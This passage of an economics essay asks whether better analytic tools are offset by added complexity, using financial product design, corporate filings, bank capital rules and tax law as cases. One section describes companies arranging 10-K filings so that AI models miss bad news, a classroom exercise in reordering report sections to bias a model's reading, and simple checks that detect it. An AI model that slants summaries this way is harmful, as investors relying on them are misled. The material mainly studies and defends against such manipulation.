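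### Sellers who respond to learning

Carlin and Manso (2010), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, model that response, and theirs is the closest formal account of absorption. A company sells a family of mutual funds, one of which is clearly the best. A share x₀ of investors are experts who always know which. The others learn over time at speed λ, for example by reading the financial press, so that after time t the informed share is

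x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−λt)

The company earns an amount a from each informed investor and a larger amount b from each uninformed one. It can change its funds or fees at any time at a cost c, after which everyone but the experts has to learn again. In one of Carlin and Manso's examples, a provider opens a new low-fee fund and gradually raises the fees on the old one. Only the experts switch to the new fund.

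The company does best by making changes at regular intervals, which are shorter when uninformed customers are more profitable and longer when changes cost more. Changes are most frequent when customers learn at a moderate speed. If customers barely learn, the company has no reason to pay for a change, and if they learn very fast, each change confuses them too briefly to be worth the money.

The table shows the model's solution for the values in Carlin and Manso's example (a = 10, b = 15, c = 1, half the investors are experts, 3 per cent interest), with one unit of time taken to be a year.

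| Learning speed λ | Years between changes | Average share who know the best fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 66% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 73% |
| 2 | 1.53 | 84% |
| 2.5 | no changes | rises towards 100% |

When learning speed doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the company speeds up its changes. If it had kept to the old timetable, an average of 69 per cent of investors would have known the best fund, so the faster changes use up about two-fifths of the gain. Carlin and Manso warn that modest investor education programmes can reduce welfare, because they lead companies to spend more on pointless changes. That spending is a real loss, but in this example customers still end up better informed at every step.

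The result changes if the same technology also helps the seller. With the other values held constant and interest ignored, the average informed share depends only on λ multiplied by c. Suppose new tools double the speed at which customers learn and halve the cost of redesigning a product. The company then makes changes twice as often, and customers are on average as well informed as before, so complexity has used up the whole gain. AI could plausibly both speed up learning and lower redesign costs. Vokata mentions online platforms that already offer made-to-order designs, which presumably lower c. The European, American and Brazilian data end between 2010 and 2019, before savers could ask a language model to explain a payoff formula, so the data cannot show which effect is larger.

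The strategy also stops being profitable if changes cost too much. Contrary to Carlin's earlier model, competition discourages it too, because a company with a smaller market share has fewer confused customers from whom to recover the fixed cost.

There is a little evidence of such a response in practice. In an earlier draft of the study of American products, Vokata (2023) reports that when buyers began to see a product's fair value, from which they could work out the fee, banks more often added features that let a product end early. These features made fees harder to compare, probably because a 2 per cent fee is modest over two years but steep over three months. The disclosure therefore became less useful to buyers. This evidence passes the first test and, because of the timing, partly passes the second. Settling the third would require evidence on what buyers paid before and after the disclosure.

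### Tampering that buyers cannot detect

More computing power may not help buyers if the seller can hide something in a problem that no computer can solve in reasonable time. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows how this could work with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are claims on pools of loans and trade mostly among professional investors.

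In their example, a seller owns many classes of loans. Loans in some classes, called "lemons", always default, while loans in the other classes default half the time. Only the seller knows which classes are lemons. The seller sorts the loans into pools and sells a product on each pool that pays out if defaults stay below a limit. Random sorting spreads the lemons evenly, so they do little harm. A dishonest seller packs extra lemons into some pools.

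In a pool of 100 ordinary loans, about 50 default, and the chance of more than 60 defaults is roughly 2 per cent. If ten of the loans are lemons, meaning they are certain to default, that chance rises to about 12 per cent.

Buyers can see which loans are in which pool, so they could look for a group of loan classes that appear together in the same pools suspiciously often. A buyer with unlimited computing power would find it by checking every possible set of lemons, but there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 lemon classes from 1,000. If a buyer relied on this kind of search, a computer a thousand times faster could only handle a market about 15 per cent larger, so a seller could cancel the improvement by adding 150 classes of loans. There is no known shortcut. The task is equivalent to finding a hidden dense subgraph, a small and unusually well-connected group of points in a large network.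 Computer scientists believe this problem is intractable, but the result depends on that conjecture, which is unproven.

Better algorithms have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010) gives a method for a closely related problem, but the group it finds may be less dense than the best one by a factor that grows with the fourth root of the number of points. Braverman and Pasricha found another hard problem, pricing options on options, in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*. For a class of these where the buyer must know the underlying value to within one part in a thousand, pricing takes on the order of 10^18 steps with three layers and 10^24 with four. The seller needs only one more clause to add a layer that multiplies the buyer's computing by a million.

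*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) proposes that sellers follow a prescribed pattern when assigning loans to pools. Testing whether an arbitrary pattern contains a dense group may be infeasible, but mathematicians know how to construct patterns that provably contain none. The seller can still choose where in the pattern to put each loan, but gains little from it, and a buyer only has to confirm that the seller followed the pattern. The proof covers loans that tend to default together in a recession, although each loan can appear in only a limited number of pools. A regulator could require such patterns, or honest sellers could adopt them to win customers.

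### Standard terms, disclosure and bans

Brazil already requires some standardisation. Its exchange keeps a list of approved payoff formulas, and a bank must ask permission to use any other. De Genaro and colleagues found 28 types in use. Inexperienced buyers still did badly on complex products, so a shared list is not enough to protect people who cannot evaluate the formulas on it. The list may nevertheless have made screening easier for brokers, who could learn 28 formulas instead of thousands.

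From 2010, France's market regulator allowed no more than three features in a product's formula if buyers could lose their capital. In Célérier and Vallée's data, at least three-quarters of all products had three features or fewer, so by their way of counting the rule would have affected a minority. Limiting the number of features also doesn't limit how difficult each one is. In 2011, Belgium's regulator asked banks to voluntarily stop selling particularly complex products to individuals. Norway had gone furthest, banning sales to retail investors in 2008.

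A European directive of 2007 made distributors reveal their commercial and management fees, and Célérier and Vallée suggest that this gave banks more reason to hide their profit in the payoff formula. The directive also required banks to check whether complex products suited a customer, but it classed most structured products as "non-complex" because they took the legal form of ordinary investment funds. Aoyagi and Sato (2026) make a theoretical case against full transparency in fund management. Managers whose every holding is visible may take excessive risks to look skilled, so investors can do better if they see somewhat less. This argument concerns a manager's trades and does not justify hiding the price of a product.

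The best argument against a ban like Norway's is that it would also stop sales of products that benefit households, such as those Swedish banks introduced between 2002 and 2007. These products guaranteed the buyer's capital and paid more if the stock market rose. *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?* (2023), by Calvet, Célérier, Sodini and Vallée, found that households that bought them could expect higher returns on their savings as a whole, and that the effect was strongest among people who had previously avoided risk.

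## Company reports written for machine readers

US public companies must file an annual report, called the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Most of its text describes the business and its property, gives management's account of the year, and presents the audited financial statements with their footnotes. Investors, analysts and SEC staff use the report to oversee managers who know far more about the company than they do.

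Managers writing a 10-K have less freedom than a bank designing a payoff formula, because the law fixes much of what the report must cover and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. But managers still choose the words and decide how much to add. For the past two decades, many of their readers have been computer programs.

### Why the reports doubled in length

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies. The median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. At 250 words a minute, the time needed to read it rose from about an hour and a half to more than three hours. Over the same period, sentences that appeared more than once in the same report grew from about 800 words of the median report to almost 3,300. The amount of boilerplate and the amount of text carried over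 from the previous year both tripled, while specific names, dates and figures became a smaller share of the whole.

To find out what companies had added, Dyer and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Out of 150 topics, three grew far more than the rest:

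- the current value of assets and write-downs of that value, by about 4,300 words
- internal controls, meaning a company's safeguards against errors and fraud in its accounts, by 2,200
- risks to the business, by 2,100.

Each topic grew sharply when a new rule took effect: an accounting standard on fair value, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC's 2005 requirement for a section on risk factors. Changes in the companies explain much less of the growth. After adjustment for size, number of business lines, losses and other characteristics, reports grew by about 4 per cent a year, enough to nearly double their length over the period.

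Dyer and colleagues attribute virtually all of the growth to the three topics, which seems too strong. The median lengths of these topics rose by a combined 8,600 words or so, while the median report grew by about 27,000. The topic medians need not add up to the median for whole reports, because a topic that most companies don't discuss can have a median near zero. Still, other causes could explain part of the gap. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one finding.

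The link to new rules is still good evidence against explaining the longer reports by absorption alone. Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley because of accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, not because investors had better software. In the notation C = B × A^e, most of the growth in reports looks like a change in B. Some of the added text also records extra oversight, such as an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls. But companies for which the rules were less relevant also wrote more, and what they added was often boilerplate.

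There is one sign that easier processing led to longer reports. Dyer and colleagues cite research by Blankespoor, who found that companies included more figures after the introduction of XBRL, a format that tags numbers so that programs can read them. The added figures were probably of a kind that readers wanted.

### Avoiding words on a published list

Programs downloaded annual and quarterly reports 360,861 times in 2003 and around 165 million times in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). These counts overstate the growth in reading, because a program can download the same file many times without analysing it. They still show that managers had good reason to expect machine readers.

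Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used these downloads to measure how much of a company's readership consists of machines. As a second measure, they used the share of the company owned by investment firms equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that were easier for programs to process, for example with tables that software could pick out, and used fewer words that the programs would count as negative.

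The simplest programs of this kind score a report's tone by counting the negative words that appear on a list. If a report of 50,000 words contains 750 of them, it scores 1.5 per cent negative. A manager who replaces 150 of them with neutral words lowers the score to 1.2 per cent without removing any facts.

For years the usual list of negative words came from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. In *When is a Liability not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2009) found that almost three-quarters of the words it marked as negative in company reports are not usually negative in finance, such as "liability", an ordinary accounting term. They published a list for financial text in a journal in 2011, and anyone could then look up which words to avoid.

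Cao and colleagues treated the publication of this list as a natural experiment. They found that the decline was concentrated in words on the new list, after it came out, at companies with many machine readers, as expected if managers were writing for the programs. If managers had simply become more cheerful, words from both lists should have become rarer. Some companies may have adapted before publication, because Loughran and McDonald had posted a draft online in January 2009, but that would tend to make the measured effect too small. A second event, the 2018 release of Google's language model BERT, which interprets words in context, also supports the link between machine readership and tone.

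The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance and at those less likely to be sued, as Cao and colleagues would expect if managers were weighing benefits against risks. Together with the timing, this is persuasive evidence that better reading tools caused the change in wording, as the second test requires.

The study measured the format and tone of filings, but not what investors failed to learn from them. Clearer tables reduce the work of reading, so companies' changes to format added to the gain from machine reading instead of using it up. Softer wording works against readers, but only until they get a program that does more than count words.

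### How much language models help investors

The best-known evidence that language models help with long filings is no longer usable. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures were much shorter than the originals and explained share price reactions better. It measured "bloat" by how much of a document the summary cut, and linked it to less efficient prices. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew the paper in October 2025 because one of them had tried to replicate the key results and the new analyses did not support the original findings.

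*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) offers more limited evidence. In its field experiment, investors on virtual conference calls asked 46 per cent more questions when they were given an AI summary of the company's annual report, and their questions kept closer to the topics in the summary. More questions do not necessarily mean better oversight, and a summary that leaves out a problem could steer investors away from it.

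*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) tests whether models can choose shares. Combining a model's score for a company with a second score based on its regulatory filings generally improved the results, even when the prompts already asked for step-by-step reasoning. One model did worse with the filings. The improvement suggests that filings still contain information models can use, although companies typically publish them after a delay of one to two months.

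Professional investors have already changed how they read company filings. In Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), an executive at the market intelligence company AlphaSense describes asking the company's software whether Tesla has changed its accounting policies in recent years and getting an answer with citations. Investors used to search for such changes by keyword. A fund manager interviewed for the article thinks that burying information in a document no longer hides it.

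### Writing for language models

Bloomberg Government reports that some companies, which it does not name, now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, uses the technique as a class exercise. Students may reorder the paragraphs and sections of a company's report but not rewrite them. Reordering can be enough to produce a more favourable reading, because some models attend less to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

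An investor who suspects this kind of reordering can check for it with little effort by giving the model one section at a time, or by shuffling the sections and seeing whether the answer changes. Reordering will probably work mainly on people who paste in a whole report and accept the first summary, so it may widen the gap between careful and careless readers more than it reduces what the market as a whole can learn.

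Much of the adaptation is done openly and appears helpful. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) advises investor relations officers on how to get models to use their company's verified figures instead of third-party sources such as Reddit. USTP's *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting* reports that companies that publish annual reports as web pages appear three times as often in ChatGPT's answers as those that use PDFs, and that the answers are more accurate. The format may not explain the whole difference, because an agency that works on online reports took part in the research, and companies that pay for web versions may be better known to begin with.

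SEC chairman Paul Atkins is considering cuts to the sections of company reports on risk factors and executive pay. Levy thinks AI makes the length of reports increasingly irrelevant and that the SEC should instead study how managers slant them for AI readers. He is probably right that length matters less for readers. But the SEC's economists and lawyers also worry about the burden on companies, which have to verify and stand behind every statement. That burden may discourage companies from going public.

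### Fewer forecasts after ChatGPT

A company can also respond to better readers by telling them less. Many managers voluntarily publish forecasts of their companies' results. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper that the accounting professor Jeremy Bertomeu has presented, is the closest thing to a direct test of absorption in company reporting. It examines what happened to these forecasts after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

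The paper starts with a model of a manager who knows how the company is doing and decides whether to disclose it. Human readers sometimes overlook a disclosure, so when they see nothing, they cannot tell whether the manager kept quiet. AI readers never overlook a disclosure, but when a company is silent, they may mistake unrelated material for news from it. These errors encourage silence because AI readers may think a silent company has disclosed good news, and because investors who know about the errors give less credit to genuine disclosures.

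To test the prediction, the researchers compared companies followed by financial analysts with technical backgrounds, who seemed more likely to use AI, with companies that had no such analysts. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT launched. Afterwards, the number of forecasts issued by the first group fell relative to the second, by 19.8 per cent of the average rate. The decline began one quarter after the launch and was larger at companies with foreign operations. Investors absorbed the information in forecasts faster than before, but the total information in share prices did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

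Full absorption would produce this pattern, but so would a modest gain that the study was too small or too short to detect. The data end in 2023, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the result. The comparison also depends on the two groups differing in their use of AI. In the survey the paper cites, 46 per cent of workers with science or technology degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40 per cent of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. That is a small difference to explain a fall of almost a fifth. Companies with technically trained analysts may also have had more reason to rethink their forecasts when AI began to change their industries.

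The mechanism may not last either, because it relies on errors that the researchers documented in ChatGPT 3.5, which often supplied a forecast where a company had issued none. By the same reasoning, the effect would reverse if AI readers stopped making such errors. They would detect every disclosure, so investors would take silence as bad news and managers would have more reason to publish.

### Whether prices became more informative

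Share prices offer a broader measure of the outcome. If investors understand companies better, the ones they value highly today should turn out to earn more later. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, measured how much of the variation in companies' future earnings current prices predict. In its basic form, the calculation for a given year is

price informativeness = b × σ

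where σ is the spread across companies in the ratio of market value to assets (in logarithms), and b is how much higher later earnings are for each unit of that ratio, after allowing for current earnings. Informativeness is low if investors value all companies alike, or if the differences in value have little to do with what the companies go on to earn.

By this measure, prices since 1960 have become more informative about earnings three to five years ahead. The improvement was concentrated in growth companies (those valued mainly for their expected expansion), companies with heavily traded shares and those with many institutional investors. However, the result is not very robust. In an earlier version of the study, Bai and colleagues used stock and bond prices to forecast earnings and found that prices had not become more informative since 1960, even though information technology had improved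 enormously.

The result also depends on which companies are studied. Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2018), in *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, found that most of the improvement in price informativeness among S&P 500 companies came from the companies getting larger. Suppose informativeness is 6 for large companies and 2 for small ones. If the share of large companies rises from half to three-quarters, the average rises from 4 to 5, even though prices are no more informative for companies of either size. In the actual data, prices became less informative for the average public company.

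*Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2022), a later version, separates two reasons why a price might predict earnings poorly: investors may have little data about the company, or its future may be hard to predict even with good data. This is close to the distinction between capability and complexity. After separating the two, they found that data had become more abundant for large growth companies relative to others. Their explanation is that information about a company is worth more when investors have more money at stake in it. As the biggest companies grew, investors had more to gain from using the new analytic capability on them.

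Small companies therefore provide weaker evidence of absorption than the flat or declining informativeness of their prices suggests. Computing power rose across the market, but investors may have used little of the increase to study small companies. If so, small companies fail the first test. Large growth companies pass it, and their prices became more informative, which is hard to reconcile with an absorption rate of 1. Managers' efforts to please machine readers seem to have used up at most part of the gain.

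These price studies cover markets before ChatGPT, so they don't show how language models will affect them. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*, from socialscience.international, suggests that AI may improve short-term forecasts more than long-term ones, which depend on judgements about strategy and innovation. If that holds for current models, oversight will benefit less than the improvement in forecasts implies, because shareholders will learn next quarter's earnings soon anyway but may need years to discover that managers have invested badly.

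## Bank rules, tax codes and the growth of legal text

Congress or a regulator required much of what companies have added to their annual reports. The rules have also grown, and that complexity comes from the overseers themselves. They usually add rules to gain more control over banks, taxpayers or companies, but they may end up with less control if the rules become too hard to follow.

### Three generations of bank capital rules

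A bank's capital is the funding it gets from shareholders, who bear losses before depositors and other lenders do. An international committee of banking regulators negotiates the Basel Accords, which set minimum capital levels for banks that operate across borders. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a paper by two Bank of England officials, describes how the accords grew.

| Accord | Agreed | Pages | Main change |
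|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 1988 | 30 | Five fixed risk weights |
| Basel II | 2004 | 347 | Banks may use their own models for loans |
| Basel III | 2010 | 616, including Basel II | Higher requirements, a leverage ratio and liquidity rules |

Basel I sorted a bank's assets into broad classes and gave each class a weight between 0 and 100 per cent, depending on how risky regulators considered it. The bank multiplied its assets by their weights, added up the results and divided its capital by the total. The calculation was simple enough to do by hand, but each class mixed safer and riskier assets. If all company loans have the same weight, a bank can earn more on the same capital by lending to riskier companies. During the 1990s, banks increasingly exploited such gaps between the weights and the actual risks.

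Banks were also developing statistical models of risk. In 1996 the Basel committee let them use these models to work out the capital they needed for their trading, and Basel II extended this to loans. A bank could now estimate how likely borrowers were to default and how much it would lose if they did, instead of applying one weight to a whole class of loans. According to Haldane and Madouros, the number of calculations at a large bank rose from single figures to several million. Banks typically fitted their credit models to 20 or 30 years of data, which covers barely one crisis cycle.

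This is fairly good evidence that better tools led to more complex rules. The models came first, regulators then wrote them into the accords, and no large bank could have applied its own models by hand. Regulators also meant Basel II to encourage banks to adopt models, by lowering capital requirements for those that did. But another of their aims was to close the gaps in Basel I.

### One bank under two measures

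The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total unweighted assets. Basel III set a minimum of 3 per cent as a backstop to the risk-weighted ratio.

An imaginary bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets: $20 billion in government bonds, $50 billion in mortgages and $30 billion in company loans. If the risk weights for these assets are 0, 50 and 100 per cent respectively, its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 25 + 30 = $55 billion. Its risk-weighted ratio is 4/55, or 7.3 per cent, and its leverage ratio is 4/100, or 4 per cent. The table shows how three changes would affect the two ratios.

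| | Total assets ($bn) | Risk-weighted assets ($bn) | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 100 | 55 | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| The bank's own model cuts the mortgage weight to 15% | 100 | 37.5 | 10.7% | 4.0% |
| The bank then borrows to buy $117bn more mortgages | 217 | 55 | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| Instead, at the original weights, it swaps its government bonds for company loans | 100 | 75 | 5.3% | 4.0% |

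In the third row, the bank's risk-weighted ratio is the same as at the start, but a 2 per cent fall in its assets' value would wipe out its capital. A minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent would have stopped the bank from growing beyond $133 billion. Something similar happened before the financial crisis. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) reports that some banks' unweighted capital ratios fell as low as 2 per cent. The last row shows the weakness of the leverage ratio, which does not change when a bank replaces safe assets with risky ones.

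### Which measure predicted bank failures

Haldane and Madouros compared the two measures on about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 failed, meaning that the authorities had to wind them up or support them. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed banks were not significantly different from those of the survivors. The failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

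The result was reversed among 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets. Or the risks of small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to capture.

One test of whether complex predictions work better for simple banks used a model with five standard indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. The model was fitted to random samples of the US banks and used to predict failures among the rest. With a sample of 100 banks, the full model did worse than any single indicator, and even worse than assuming every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than liquidity alone. A model with many parameters and little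 data tends to fit accidents of the sample that do not recur. This result supports simple rules in general, but not the leverage ratio, which predicted failures poorly among the same banks.

The test of large banks is also weaker evidence about Basel II than the page counts suggest. Basel II had hardly taken effect by the end of 2006, so most of the ratios came from the older risk weights and the 1996 trading models. The result is evidence against risk weighting as banks practised it then, more than against the growth of the rules from 30 pages to 347.

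The main reply comes from Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), including Sujit Kapadia, who had worked on the research behind the earlier test. They studied 76 large banks and added a third measure, the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's reliable funding with its long-term assets. Their rules predict that a bank will fail if it falls below a threshold on any measure. The hit rate is the share of failed banks that a rule flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that it flags.

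The leverage ratio was the best single predictor, and at hit rates below 80 per cent it did as well as all three measures together. At higher hit rates, the combination gave fewer false alarms. Catching 85 per cent of the failures required a threshold of 5 per cent with the leverage ratio alone. With the combination, it required 4.15 per cent for leverage, 5.52 per cent for risk-weighted capital and 76 per cent for stable funding.

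Part of this advantage is automatic, because Buckmann and colleagues chose the thresholds that would have worked best in hindsight. A rule with three measures becomes a rule with one when the other two thresholds are set at zero, so the best three-measure rule cannot do worse than the best one-measure rule on the same data. The results broadly hold with data from 2005, which is somewhat reassuring, but both years precede the same crisis.

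Each capital measure predicted bank failure less well where regulators had enforced it. The risk-weighted ratio was the worst predictor overall, and it was the only one of the three that most regulators enforced before the crisis. In North America, where regulators also enforced a leverage ratio, the leverage ratio was the weaker predictor of the two. This is what one would expect if banks adapt to whatever regulators measure, although Buckmann and colleagues point out that regional differences in risk could also explain it. It is a good reason to use several measures that banks can't easily satisfy with the same trick. Three ratios are still much simpler than millions of calculations, although the risk-weighted ratio depends on those calculations.

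Supervisors had far more resources before this crisis than a generation earlier. In 1980, the UK had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance. By 2011, it had one for every 300. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's quarterly reporting form for bank holding companies grew from 547 spreadsheet columns in 1986 to 2,271 in 2011. More than a third of the largest banks still failed in the crisis. This pattern is consistent with an absorption rate of 1 or more, but banks had also become larger and more interconnected for reasons largely unrelated to supervisors' tools.

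### How statutes have grown

Bank regulation is an extreme case, but legal text as a whole has grown too. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) analysed all federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. In both countries the text grew to more than one and a half times its 1994 length. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) extends this kind of analysis to regulations, which government agencies write to fill in the details of statutes, but leaves the causes of the changes to later research.

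Katz and colleagues also counted cross-references and structural elements, such as chapters, sections and paragraphs. The number of structural elements grew fastest in the United States, while the number of cross-references grew fastest in Germany. Growth in either can make the law harder to use, because a reader has to combine information from more places.

Word counts don't measure how much sections of a text depend on one another. If a section relies on definitions in three other sections, and each of those relies on three more, someone who follows all the references has to read 13 sections. Counting cross-references helps detect this problem, but mapping them as a network is better because it also shows which sections they lead to.

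Katz and colleagues used such a map to find out what the new text was about. They simulated a reader who follows references at random, and grouped chapters into one topic if the reader tended to stay among them. Official headings were little help, since a single title of the US Code covers both Social Security and space activities. Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and taxes, environmental protection and immigration also grew strongly. Some topics shrank, such as German law on war restitution.

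This pattern suggests that governments wrote more law mainly because they were doing more. Haldar's guess that word processors made very long bills possible could still be right, because easier drafting would let laws grow wherever politicians wanted them to. But drafters had word processors whatever the topic, so the differences between topics must have other causes.

### Tax law after tax software

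Tax-preparation software is a better test of whether tools cause complexity, because it spread quickly and helps much more with arithmetic than with record-keeping. Zelenak (2010), in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era*, argues that the US Congress used to avoid making large numbers of taxpayers do long calculations, because they would have objected, and that software removed this constraint. Computers prepared 13 per cent of individual tax returns for 1987, 67 per cent for 1997 and 89 per cent for 2006.

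Two complicated tax calculations spread over roughly the same period. The alternative minimum tax makes people work out their tax a second time under different rules and pay the higher amount. It applied to 20,000 taxpayers in 1970, 1.3 million in 2001 and 4.1 million in 2007. Phase-outs reduce a tax break as income rises. Congress used few of them before the 1980s, added several in 1986 and 1990, and in 1997 attached them to a series of new tax breaks for children, education and saving. By 2006, phase-outs affected more than 70 million of the 138 million individual returns.

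Software can easily apply a phase-out that people would find hard to notice. In one of Zelenak's examples, a couple with children are in the 25 per cent tax bracket and expect to keep $750 of an extra $1,000. But the extra income also reduces their child tax credit by $50, so they keep $700. Parents may also count on a tax credit when they choose a college and learn too late that they earn too much to get it.

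Zelenak thinks it is probably impossible to prove that software caused the change, but doubts that the timing is a coincidence. The timing is only partly convincing as evidence. When Congress added the phase-outs of 1986, computers prepared only about one return in eight. The minimum tax reached more taxpayers after 2001 mainly because Congress cut the ordinary income tax without changing the minimum tax to match.

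One of Zelenak's footnotes also offers something close to a comparison group. Some deductions apply only to spending above a certain percentage of income, and some credits increase with income before they level off. These rules are about as hard to compute as phase-outs, yet they did not multiply as software spread. Zelenak explains that Congress wanted to raise tax rates without saying so and to limit new tax breaks to people on low and middle incomes, and these rules did not suit those aims. Software seems to have removed an obstacle to complex rules, while politics determined which ones Congress wrote.

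Added complexity can also make a rule better. The US tax authority used to accept the Rule of 78s, a rough shortcut for calculating interest on instalment loans. In 1982 Hewlett-Packard introduced the first mass-market handheld financial calculator, and the next year the authority stopped accepting the shortcut for most loans because it misstated the true cost of borrowing. The more exact method required more arithmetic, which people could now do on a calculator.

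Software has kept tax calculations manageable, but taxpayers probably understand their taxes less well than before, since people who could once see how their tax was calculated now get a figure from a program. Zelenak argues that this prevents them from judging whether the system is fair, but doesn't directly measure what taxpayers understand.

Research on road tolls suggests that convenience can weaken oversight. A post from the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, cites the economist Amy Finkelstein's finding that electronic payment makes tolls up to 40 per cent higher than they would otherwise be, because drivers don't notice what they are paying. If the same applies to taxes, voters have less reason to complain about complicated rules when software makes them less painful.

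### Other reasons for complex tax law

Complaints about complex tax law are much older than tax software. *Sources of Tax Complexity* (1997) cites a 1944 article calling for a simpler income tax. *The Easy Case Against Tax Simplification* (Donaldson, 2003) lists causes that would exist with any technology, including the use of taxes to influence behaviour, frequent changes in the law and the complexity of the economy. The Tax Policy Center adds that much of the complexity exists to cut taxes. People who benefit from a special deduction have a strong reason to defend it, while everyone else loses only a little from a longer tax code.

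Lobbying is another possible cause. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Software Rules Tax Preparation But at What Cost*, the maker of TurboTax, the most widely used tax preparation program, has an interest in keeping the tax code complex and has lobbied heavily against return-free filing in California. Under return-free filing, people with simple finances don't have to prepare their own tax returns. This shows that a company can profit from complexity and defend the need for its product, but not that TurboTax's maker was responsible for the minimum tax or the phase-outs.

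### Arguments that regulators cannot follow

Banks also try to influence the rules, and Hakenes and Schnabel model what happens when their arguments are too sophisticated for the regulator. A bad bank needs stricter regulation and a good bank doesn't, but only the bank knows which it is. Each bank searches for arguments against regulation, which the model represents as drawing coloured balls from an urn at a cost. Green balls are arguments against regulation, and the bank shows the regulator only a green one. In the paper's example, 80 per cent of a good bank's balls are green and 20 per cent of a bad bank's, so a bad bank has to search four times as long on average. The regulator can therefore learn something from being shown an argument, because a bad bank has to spend more to find one.

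Each argument also has a complexity between 0 and 1, and the bank in the example can handle anything up to 0.7. The regulator initially puts the chance that the bank is good at 50 per cent, and will relax the rules if that estimate reaches 60 per cent. It accepts only arguments with a complexity above 0.43, so that an acceptable argument is informative enough to justify relaxing the rules. With these values, the model's formulas imply that 99 per cent of good banks and 66 per cent of bad ones find an acceptable argument, so presenting one raises the regulator's estimate to the required 60 per cent.

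AI could make arguments cheaper to produce. If their average cost halved and the regulator kept the same standard, 88 per cent of bad banks would succeed, and an argument would raise the regulator's estimate to only 53 per cent. The regulator would have to raise the minimum complexity to about 0.57 to restore the estimate to 60 per cent. An agency that receives many well-written submissions is in a similar position, since a good submission is weaker evidence when anyone can produce one.

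This calculation assumes a regulator who understands every argument. Hakenes and Schnabel's main result is about a regulator who doesn't and whose career would suffer if they admitted it. Such a regulator approves arguments they can't follow, including those from bad banks, and does so more often as banks become more sophisticated. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simplifying rules, narrowing the gaps in pay and expertise between banks and regulators, and protecting regulators from career pressure. An AI model might also help, because a regulator could ask it to explain an argument without anyone knowing.

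### Why patches pile up

Kawai, Lang and Li (2017), in *Political Kludges*, explain how the law can become more complex even if nobody wants it to. Two parties take turns in power, and each can add or delete rules. Every rule pushes policy in one party's direction or the other's. If p₊ and p₋ are the amounts of each kind, then

position = p₊ − p₋

complexity = p₊ + p₋

In the model, both parties dislike complexity, but each also wants to move the policy position towards its own ideal. Because rules depend on each other, a party cannot remove only the ones it dislikes. Any deletion removes both the rules it likes and the rules it dislikes, in their existing proportions.

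Suppose there are 60 positive rules and 40 negative ones, so the position is 20 and the complexity is 100. A party that wants a position of 10 can add 10 negative rules, which raises complexity to 110. Deleting 10 positive rules would be better for everyone and reduce complexity to 90, but the party cannot delete only those. It would have to delete 50 rules, 30 positive and 20 negative, to reach the same position. Since a party can make only a limited number of changes while it is in power, it adds the 10 negative rules instead.

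Deleting a rule achieves less when the existing rules cancel each other out more, so complex policies tend to become more complex while simple ones stay simple. Patches accumulate most when power changes hands often, the parties' positions are far apart and legislation is slow. Kawai and colleagues note that these conditions also make policy more moderate, a benefit to weigh against the complexity. Their real-world example is again the minimum tax, which many people dislike but other parts of the tax system now rely on.

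None of this requires better tools, so the theory is an alternative to absorption. It even suggests some tools would help, because a party that could make more changes in the same time would reach its preferred position sooner and have more time to tidy up. AI could speed up drafting, but it wouldn't remove the vetoes and procedural votes that cause much of the delay.

### Attempts to cut the law back

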